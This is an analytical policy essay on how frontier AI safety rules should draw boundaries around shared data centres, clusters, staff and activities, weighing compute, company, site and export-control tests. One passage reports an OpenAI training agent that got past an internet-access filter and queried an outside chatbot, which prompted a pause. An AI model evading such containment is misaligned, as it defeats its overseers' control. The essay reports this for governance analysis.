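# Which Data Centres, Clusters and Staff Should Frontier AI Safety Rules Cover When Cloud Customers Share Them?

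## How frontier AI and general cloud customers share infrastructure

Frontier AI safety rules are the laws, standards and voluntary commitments that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Some cover the model itself, such as tests before release, while others cover who may enter the building, which machines may hold a copy of the model, how staff log in and what computing capacity a company must report. This second group must specify which sites, machines and staff it covers, which is hard because a frontier model often runs on machines, networks and sites that also serve ordinary cloud customers such as banks, retailers and universities.

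A *developer* is a company that trains a frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability of its time). A *cloud provider* operates computing infrastructure and rents it out, and a *tenant* is any customer whose work runs there. One company can be several of these. A machine, room or person is *in scope* when a rule covers it.

### From the chip to the cloud region

The smallest relevant unit is the AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Several accelerators share a server, also called a compute node, and servers are stacked in racks. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how fast links such as NVLink connect accelerators within a rack and fast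 networks such as InfiniBand connect servers across racks. Machines connected tightly enough to work on one job form a cluster, though laws that use the term set their own numerical thresholds.

Other terms describe physical locations. A data hall is a room of racks with common power and cooling. A data centre is a building with one or more halls, a campus is a site with several data centres, and a cloud region is a group of data centres in one part of the world that a provider sells as a single location. A hall can hold several clusters, or part of a cluster that spans several halls. A customer who orders capacity in a region may never learn which building provides it.

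Guo and Tomlinson instead divide the computing environment by function, into zones for computing, data storage, access (where users and outside data come in) and management. Their management zone corresponds roughly to the management plane, which is the software and networks operators use to allocate, configure, update and monitor machines. An administrator with enough rights there can often change a tenant's machines without having an account with the tenant.

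The most valuable thing on these machines is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and they are kept in more than one place. Hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily, sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks. Developers therefore save checkpoints, snapshots of the training state from which they can restart. A checkpoint from late in the run is close to the finished model, and it is stored away from the chips that produced it. When customers use the model, operators have to load the weights onto every set of accelerators that answers requests.

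### Who rents from whom

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of AI computing. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, on terms that vary a good deal.

Google is the clearest example of a developer that is also a cloud provider. It divides its chips among Google DeepMind (its frontier laboratory), outside cloud customers and its other AI products, in proportions that outsiders do not know. This is a large part of why Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the capacity of different chips as a number of H100s, a common Nvidia GPU. Anthropic, a direct competitor, is one of Google's outside customers, and trains and runs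 its Claude models on Google's TPUs as well as on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. As Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share listing that its suppliers might put their own computing needs first, and might learn things about its business that help them compete.

A developer can also rent a whole site. In May 2026 Anthropic took the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The landlord was SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI a few months earlier. Axios described xAI as carrying on at a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2, but two competing frontier developers shared that site, with SpaceX as owner and Anthropic as tenant. Two weeks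 later, Willison (2026) reproduced a passage of SpaceX's prospectus disclosing that the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while Anthropic rented capacity at both sites.

SpaceX is also the main example of a developer that rents out spare capacity. Colossus reportedly used less than half its computing capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. Anthropic rented about 325,000 GPUs with the associated processors, storage and networking, according to the prospectus as reported in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. SpaceX also conceded in the prospectus that balancing its own training against a customer's needs adds operational complexity. Google then signed a contract with fees from October 2026, so it is now a developer, cloud provider and tenant. "Spare" is now an imprecise term for capacity rented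 on this scale. A single customer, whom Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

Specialist GPU clouds mainly rent out AI chips. Anthropic has contracts worth about $41.3 billion with Lambda and up to $44.6 billion with Nscale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, singles out the risk that newer AI clouds may lack the mature security operations of the largest providers. These clouds may also not yet have a facility for their machines. Anthropic or Lambda can cancel $34.9 billion of their contract if Lambda does not secure the lease on a facility in time. If Lambda does secure it, a landlord will control the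 premises, while Lambda controls the machines and Anthropic controls the model.

Anthropic is now also arranging leased premises more directly. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Forlini reports, partner companies will secure the real estate and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. In such a case, a regulator would need to address both the site owners and the developer, because the developer uses the computing capacity but its own employees may not control access to the site.

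### What they share

Two customers on one campus may have nothing in common but a power line, or they may use the same chip an hour apart. The things they can share are, roughly from the most intimate to the least:

- Chips. A provider can assign a server to one tenant this week and another the next, or split it between several at once with software. The same mixing happens inside a single company. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", in the words of its filing, so a machine that answers customers in the afternoon could be running experiments at night.
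- The network that joins the servers, and the gateways that lead out to the internet.
- Storage, where checkpoints and finished weights may sit in the same service as other tenants' files, behind separate permissions.
- Identity and logging services, which settle who may log in and record what they did.
- Power and cooling, along with the industrial control systems that regulate them.
- The building: fences, doors, loading docks, cable routes.
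- Staff, from system administrators to guards and repair technicians, who may work for the provider, the landlord or a contractor.

The typical danger of sharing chips is a breakout, in which an attacker who has legitimately rented one slice of a machine escapes into the host or another customer's memory. Guo and Tomlinson list breakouts among the threats to AI data centres. In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's widely used Container Toolkit that made breakouts possible. The Atlantic Council notes that the flaw affected customers whichever cloud they used. How well a provider can separate customers from one another depends on zoning and isolation.

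There is less evidence about the items lower on the list. Guo and Tomlinson confine their draft to the computing environment and leave the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the personnel to a separate initiative. That division is sensible for engineers, but it matters to a regulator that the excluded items are the ones all tenants on a site are most likely to share.

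### What the machines do

A developer's machines do four kinds of work. Training produces the model's weights. Internal research covers the experiments that precede a training run and the company's own use of its models. Evaluation tests a model for capabilities and dangers. Serving, which engineers call inference, answers customers' requests. These kinds of work need different hardware. Training requires very many chips to work in step, while serving needs less coordination between chips. According to Tom's Hardware, this is why Colossus 1, which mixes chip generations, suited Anthropic's serving better than xAI's training.

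The best recent figures on how developers divide their compute come from Anthropic's prospectus, with some estimation by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, at most 7% to free access to Claude, and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, paying customers accounted for up to 44%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving, and that research and development had the larger share in 2024. The two companies' proportions moved in opposite directions, though over different years, so it would be rash to write a fixed ratio into a rule. Neither set of figures separates out evaluation.

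Epoch AI found that final training runs of released models accounted for less than half of spending on R&D compute at each of three developers: OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The final runs' share of the computation performed is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time. Even so, a rule that covered only the machines used for final training runs would leave out most of these companies' spending on R&D compute and all of the computing used to serve their models.

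### The harms, and two ways to misplace the boundary

Obligations on this infrastructure address four harms: model theft, sabotage, loss of control and undisclosed development. The first two are familiar from other industries. Sabotage can target the training data, the model or the service that depends on it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Undisclosed development means that someone trains a frontier model without telling the authorities they are supposed to inform. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) covers all four in some form and argues that cloud providers should carry legal duties of their own. Its examples include keeping weights from thieves, preventing attacks on AI deployments that could shut down dozens of critical services, disabling a system that spreads like a computer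 worm, and checking that developers report large training runs. Developers are also concerned about at least some of these harms. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

Each harm implies a somewhat different boundary. Theft can happen wherever a copy of the weights exists. Sabotage requires only the ability to change something, such as a dataset, a software update or a cooling system, so it extends the boundary to equipment that never holds a copy. For loss of control, the boundary depends on which networks the AI system could reach, which credentials it could use and which idle machines it could run on. Undisclosed development takes place on undeclared machines, so a boundary drawn around declared sites cannot cover it.

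Safety rules can cover too many people. Suppose a legislature required background checks for everyone with physical or remote access to any data centre where a frontier model runs. A retailer that keeps its stock records on the same campus would have to vet its database staff and would gain nothing by it. The number of customers in this position could be very large. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that the five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a more tentative piece whose figure may be for a slightly later date, puts the world's stock at around 20 million. On those numbers, more than half of all AI computing capacity is used for something else, even excluding ordinary servers with no AI chips. Heim and colleagues want to keep the burden small for this reason, and would aim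 their scheme at customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

A boundary can also be too narrow. If a rule covers the training cluster but not the identity service that decides who may log in to it, an attacker can target that service instead. If the rule covers only training sites, it stops protecting the weights as soon as the model goes on sale. Anthropic says its 2026 agreement with Amazon provides for more serving capacity in Asia and Europe, and the machines there need the weights to answer requests. A rule's wording can leave gaps too. Heim and colleagues insist that an AI company should not escape its duties by classing its computing as internal use or by declining to count itself as a customer. Without such a provision, a rule on cloud customers would bind Anthropic at Colossus 2 but not SpaceX, which trains Grok on the same site.

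## What an obligation can attach to: company, model, site, cluster or activity

A rule on cloud customers misses SpaceX at Colossus 2 because it applies only to customers. Lawmakers could instead attach a duty to something broader: a company, a model, a site, a cluster or an activity such as a training run. Each option covers different machines and people on the same campus.

Lawmakers also have to choose both a trigger, which is the fact that makes a duty apply, and an object, which is whatever the company must then protect, test or report. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the two need not match. A law could apply to any company that has trained one sufficiently large model, and then regulate everything risky the company does, including work unrelated to that model. The distinction matters for shared infrastructure because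 most existing triggers are properties of models, but a thief or saboteur has to reach a model through machines, buildings and people.

### The model

Most frontier AI laws define which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. Once a model exceeds the threshold, the developer's duties apply wherever it keeps a copy, whether in its own data hall, on a rented cluster or in a cloud region on another continent. This suits an industry in which developers keep signing contracts with new hosting providers, because the rule doesn't need amending when the weights move.

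The case for a training compute threshold is largely that it can be applied early and limits the burden of regulation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it and know it in advance, and that outsiders can check it. Capability tests come later. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) observes, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then someone may have stolen it. Knowing early matters even more for physical security, because guards, vetted technicians and a separate network have to be in place before the first valuable checkpoint exists. A compute threshold also exempts small developers automatically, which is why Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends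 it as the best tool for limiting the regulatory burden. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that training compute relates directly to the hardware, so rules on models could work together with rules on infrastructure such as data centres.

A compute threshold can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly too small to meet the 10^26 threshold that California had just debated, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) supports keeping the thresholds but describes four ways for a developer to reach frontier capability beneath one: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand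 an existing model, or use more computing power for each answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use have both become more important.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime uses training compute as its trigger, and none attaches a duty to inference. Machines that serve a model therefore come into scope only because they hold a copy of a model that qualified through its training. If the model did not qualify, even a data hall with 100,000 chips serving it is out of scope.

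Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law should include the computing that produced synthetic training data, whether it should count work twice when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, and how it should treat a model that keeps learning in use. Regulators cannot easily check a developer's count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews rules in three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on figures companies report themselves. Outsiders have only estimates. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state laws with international ones by the Washington think tank CSIS, Epoch AI's list in May 2026 had three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the true number could well be higher.

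Rules can also let an official designate models that fall below a compute threshold. The European AI Office can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, notes that the office may consider benchmark results, the size of the data set and the number of business users, among other things, and that a scientific panel can alert it to models that the numerical criteria miss.

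The US executive order of June 2, 2026 relies on capability alone to determine which models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the National Law Review. Taking part is voluntary. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* gives August 1, 2026 as the deadline for designing the framework. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order's infrastructure provisions aim to defend the systems of the government and critical infrastructure operators, not the data centres where the models run.

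Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good argument against a compulsory capability trigger. If finding a dangerous property brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. The June order partly avoids this problem by having the government run the tests, although a developer can still decline to take part.

### What the laws require of the infrastructure

The EU has the most direct wording. Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". The Act does not define that phrase. The lack of a definition hardly matters where a developer owns a building and uses it only for the model. But if the model occupies forty racks in a rented hall, its physical infrastructure could be the racks, the hall, or the whole building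 with its power and cooling.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which is voluntary and helps companies comply, is more specific. Its security measures for unreleased weights include keeping a register of every device and location that stores them and limiting physical access to data centres to staff who need it. A data centre is therefore covered if it holds a copy of the weights. The access limit suits a building with one occupant better than one that other tenants' technicians also need to enter.

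California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

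That wording covers weights on anyone's premises, but only the developer has to arrange their protection. It doesn't mention buildings, clusters or cloud providers. The act does mention a cloud computing cluster elsewhere, but that is CalCompute, a public facility that a state consortium is supposed to plan. The act also doesn't define "unreleased", though a sentence of guidance could settle its meaning. The natural reading is that weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them, so the weights of Claude or GPT models would qualify even while customers use those models. On a narrower reading, a model stops being unreleased when it goes on sale, and the duty would then lapse just as copies spread to serving sites around the world.

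New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, ended up with the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, resembles the other two laws but requires evaluation by an independent third party, so it places duties on evaluators as well as developers. According to CSIS, both laws require security measures, which it describes as physical or cybersecurity policies that keep unauthorised people away from the model and protect its weights.

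Cloud providers have no duties under any of these laws, including New York's and Illinois's, unless they are also developers. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53's framework duty contains a rule for facilities that several customers share. California came closest to imposing such duties with SB 1047, which would have required operators of computing clusters to know who their customers were, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS reports that even the EU legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered duties for compute providers.

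Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all publish voluntary safety frameworks, and these too have generally started from the model. Bommasani and colleagues describe such frameworks as setting explicit risk thresholds based on measured capabilities. The model's capabilities are therefore the trigger, and sites and systems matter only as places where a dangerous model needs protecting. This leaves a gap for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also host models that other companies trained. A framework triggered by a company's own models does not establish what that company should do when it hosts someone else's. Anthropic has separately proposed a transparency framework for legislators to adopt, and CSIS was surprised to find no security measures in it.

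### The company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer as a whole. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Anthropic would easily exceed that threshold. Based on the figures in its prospectus, it spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

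Ball and Ramakrishnan base their approach on financial regulation because they think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. Drug regulators can approve products one at a time because a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products depend on how the bank behaves from day to day, so US law regulates many financial firms as firms. A frontier developer's models change constantly, and a failure in one part of the company can spread to the rest, for example when the company uses a badly behaved model to train its successors or monitor its own security.

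A company-based rule automatically covers many things that a model-based rule misses. Their examples include a foreign government stealing an algorithmic secret to build its own models, and a poorly vetted new employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Both concern infrastructure and staff rather than a particular model. A company-based rule also removes the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, since the developer can report regularly on everything it is training, storing or running.

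Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a developer could avoid the threshold by splitting itself into several companies, because courts and regulators have long experience of treating companies under common control as one, and the few firms at the frontier would find such a split hard to hide. SB 53's revenue test uses the same idea when it counts affiliates. This approach does not help with shared data centres, because a developer and its cloud provider are usually separate businesses under separate control. The company that runs the building therefore stays out of scope unless it develops frontier models itself, as SpaceX and Google do. A specialist cloud that only rents out chips would not be covered, however many copies of Claude it held, and neither would its landlord.

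The most developed objection came from Bommasani and colleagues, three weeks before the Carnegie paper. They advise against general developer-level thresholds because small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did in China. They add that a test of company size can cover a huge business in another industry that is only trying AI out, because it does not separate the company's AI work from its other work. This second point has little force against the $1 billion test, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI development and not headcount or total sales. The first still applies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of it. They write that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they have no very good answer for what those rules would miss.

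Supporters of compute thresholds can add that a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses, while a company's research budget is visible only in its own accounts. But they make more modest claims for these thresholds than the dispute suggests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends them as an imperfect way to find models that deserve a closer look, and Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute, if at all, only as a first filter.

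Legislators have mostly combined tests of the model with tests of the company. SB 53 began with a compute test. An analysis by the California State Assembly records an amendment adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small start-ups, and the final act raised it to $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a mixed design could be a sensible intermediate step. However, a well-funded laboratory that has trained a very large model but sold nothing falls below the revenue threshold, so it escapes the framework duty, including the part about securing weights. A test based on research spending would cover such a laboratory.

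Two recent American schemes also attach obligations to the company. Lawfare sets out a plan for a self-regulatory body, like those in the securities industry, whose rules would bind all frontier developers as members. The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent machines to some of those companies, are not among the signatories.

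On the evidence so far, the company is a good trigger for security duties because it is stable and includes the people. But the duties need a further limit on what they cover. Google is plainly a frontier developer, and a duty that applied to "Google's systems" would cover the servers behind its maps and email.

### The site and the cluster

A site is the easiest unit to find. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need a data centre drawing about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody can hide or move a building like that. At the time, the US government required companies to report large data centres, and he proposed building on that requirement in stages. Auditors would first receive anonymised reports on how much the chips were running, and inspectors might later visit to check that nobody had tampered with chips or diverted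 them. The aim was to detect undisclosed development, which would not appear on a list of declared models.

An obligation attached to a site covers everything there, including the retailer's stock records. A size threshold also leaves out small serving sites, even though each can hold a complete copy of the weights. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would be less compelling if developers learned to spread training over many locations.

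Attaching the obligation to the cluster excludes the retailer, because the trigger is the capacity of a connected set of machines, in operations per second, and ordinary servers in the next hall don't count towards it. Regulators can apply this test before the machines are used, and it applies equally to training, experiments and answering customers. This is a strong attraction for international agreements, where governments may not trust what developers tell them about their models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Three of them set capacity levels above which machines would need licensing or monitoring: 10^18 operations per second, 10^17, and just 16 H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 10^17 is about a hundred H100s. The 16-chip threshold would cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

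A rule with a capacity test, covering only clusters above a certain speed, would leave out storage and identity services because they do very little arithmetic.

### The activity

An obligation can also attach to an activity, such as a training run. Belfield's scheme would first require developers to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do, and eventually they might need permission to start. Companies would also report large computing jobs that they ran for foreign customers. Rules of this kind place the smallest burden on everyone else, because they cover a cluster only while the run lasts, not when the next customer uses it. That suits a company like Anthropic, which moves its machines between kinds of work.

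A duty attached to an activity can miss what remains after the activity ends. A checkpoint is still worth stealing a month after the training run, and an administrator who gained access during the run may still have it. The duty can also cover too much if it defines the activity too broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that regulated the use of AI in decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed a written risk plan before advertising a vacancy on social media. A duty on "AI training" that didn't specify the scale or type of model would likewise apply too widely across a cloud.

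In September 2026, OpenAI announced a self-imposed pause defined by activity. On September 20, an agent in one of its training runs got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer.

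The statement specifies a group of models and types of work, but no place. Including tool use makes sense for loss of control, since an agent needs tools to affect anything outside its own machine. The wording also let OpenAI give the idle chips to smaller models and let other tenants in the same buildings carry on as before. But it would be hard to enforce as law. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" limits only the inference or also the training and evaluation, and "most capable" has no numerical threshold. An inspector also could not tell from the outside whether a server was running a paused model or a permitted one, so the regulator would need records from OpenAI or its cloud providers. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, assumed that cloud providers could identify and report relevant training work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes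 that nobody has tested how accurate or complete such reports would be when a customer is trying to evade them.

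## Size thresholds and the adding up of linked sites

A rule that covers only large clusters needs a measure of size that an inspector can check. Legislators and regulators have tried computing speed, network speed and electrical power. Whichever they choose, they also have to decide which machines to add together, because developers now run single training jobs across several buildings.

### The first capacity tests

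Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the federal government. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own test, the requirement covered machines that were in a single data centre, were "transitively" connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same set.

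The network condition was meant to separate AI clusters from large groups of ordinary servers, which can have a lot of total computing power but can't work together on one job. But some ordinary cloud servers already had 100 Gbit/s connections in 2023. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that raised the figure to 300 Gbit/s and kept the 10^20 threshold. The higher figure still covered servers for AI training, which commonly have a 400 Gbit/s connection for each GPU. The proposal also no longer required the machines to be in one data centre.

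California's SB 1047 set thresholds of 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s, also without the single-building condition. Its duties went beyond reporting. A cluster's operator would have had to know who its customers were, assess whether any customer who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill intended to do so, and be able to shut the work down.

None of the three tests is in force. The governor vetoed SB 1047, President Trump revoked the executive order, and the Commerce Department never finalized its proposal. So nobody knows how well a 10^20 threshold works in practice.

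### How many chips make 10^20?

The answer depends on how precisely the chips calculate. AI chips can work with numbers 16 bits long, or with shorter numbers that are less exact but faster to process. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and about 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. Dividing 10^20 by each gives:

- at BF16, 10^20 ÷ (9.895 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips
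- at FP8, 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips

Both figures are for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip processes every number. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips numbers that the software has set to zero. At the sparse 8-bit speed, about 25,300 H100s would be enough.

Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in one building. Their computing capacity is well below the reporting threshold if measured at BF16, but above it at FP8. The 2023 order referred only to "integer or floating-point operations", without naming a precision. A regulator could reasonably have insisted on the fastest format the chips support, and the company could have replied that the words "for training AI" limited the test to the format it used for training. The Commerce Department's proposal removed one source of doubt by excluding sparsity, but it didn't specify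 the number of bits.

US export controls deal with this by using a different unit, Total Processing Performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines TPP as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, times the length of the numbers in bits. The doubling counts the multiplication and the addition in each step as separate operations. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. It has a TPP of 15,832 at both lengths (989.5 × 16 and 1,979 × 8), because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed.

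The table shows what each kind of threshold means for two generations of Nvidia chips, using the TPP values in the National Law Review article. The last column is for the threshold in the US export rule of November 2026.

| Chip | TPP | 10^20 at 16 bits | 10^20 at 8 bits | 10^20 at 4 bits | 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,832 | 101,000 | 50,500 | not supported | 758 |
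| B200 | 36,000 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 | 334 |

TPP is not perfectly neutral either. The newer B300 scores 54,000, 50% more than the B200, because Nvidia made it faster at 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the two chips are about equally fast, so an operator who trains at 8 bits gets a higher TPP count from B300s without getting more training done. I still expect TPP to cause fewer disputes than a bare count of operations, because everyone gets the same number for the same chip.

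### The export rule of November 2026

The most detailed capacity test now in force is section 744.24 of the US export regulations, which took effect on November 19, 2026. It controls foreign access to American chips and comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. The Federal Register text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the aim as keeping certain foreign actors from using advanced computing power based on US technology. Companies based in China could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, and the rule is meant to stop that. It is not a safety rule and doesn't require anyone to test a model, protect its weights or vet staff. It also removes an export control on model weights that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never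 enforced.

The rule is useful here because BIS had to solve several of the problems that a safety rule for shared data centres would face.

A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A company whose ultimate parent is based in one of them counts too. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP values, so the threshold is 758 H100s, or four of the latest racks of 72 B300s. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second, less than a hundredth of the 10^20 threshold in the 2023 order.

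This threshold depends on how much computing power restricted customers can use, not on the size of the data centre. A site in Japan with 20,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a company from Shanghai (about 11.1 million TPP) without crossing it. Renting out another 100 would bring the total to about 12.7 million, which is over the threshold. The wording then appears to cover any advanced chips shipped to that data centre, even those meant for a Japanese bank, because the test depends on where the chips are going and not on who will use them. One customer's rentals can therefore create a licensing problem for other customers' equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider serving restricted customers from separate machines.

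**Linked sites.** The operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the 800 chips between two buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) summarises the definition as facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The definition sets no minimum network speed or maximum distance. This is a better test than the single-building one of 2023, since it depends on what the connection is for. But it is broad, because cloud providers do all three things every day within a region, and some do them between continents. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) has "or" where Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer has "and", so the summaries differ on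 whether sites must do all three. Two sites that only keep backup copies of each other's files would be linked under Katten's summary but not under Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's.

**Changes of use.** Under this rule, a chip can need a new licence even if it stays in place, whereas most export controls apply when goods move. If the Japanese site at first serves only local customers and crosses the threshold two years later, BIS treats the change as a transfer, and whoever has the chips needs authorisation even if they had no part in the original sale. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement. Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule came out must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, and Herbert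 Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by then is not enough.

Because restricted companies could also rent through an intermediary, the rule covers data centres whose unrestricted customers train models for a restricted company, help to train them, or just provide models to it. That last case could apply to an ordinary software business with a Chinese client. To show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, a supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, the rule presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before it ships.

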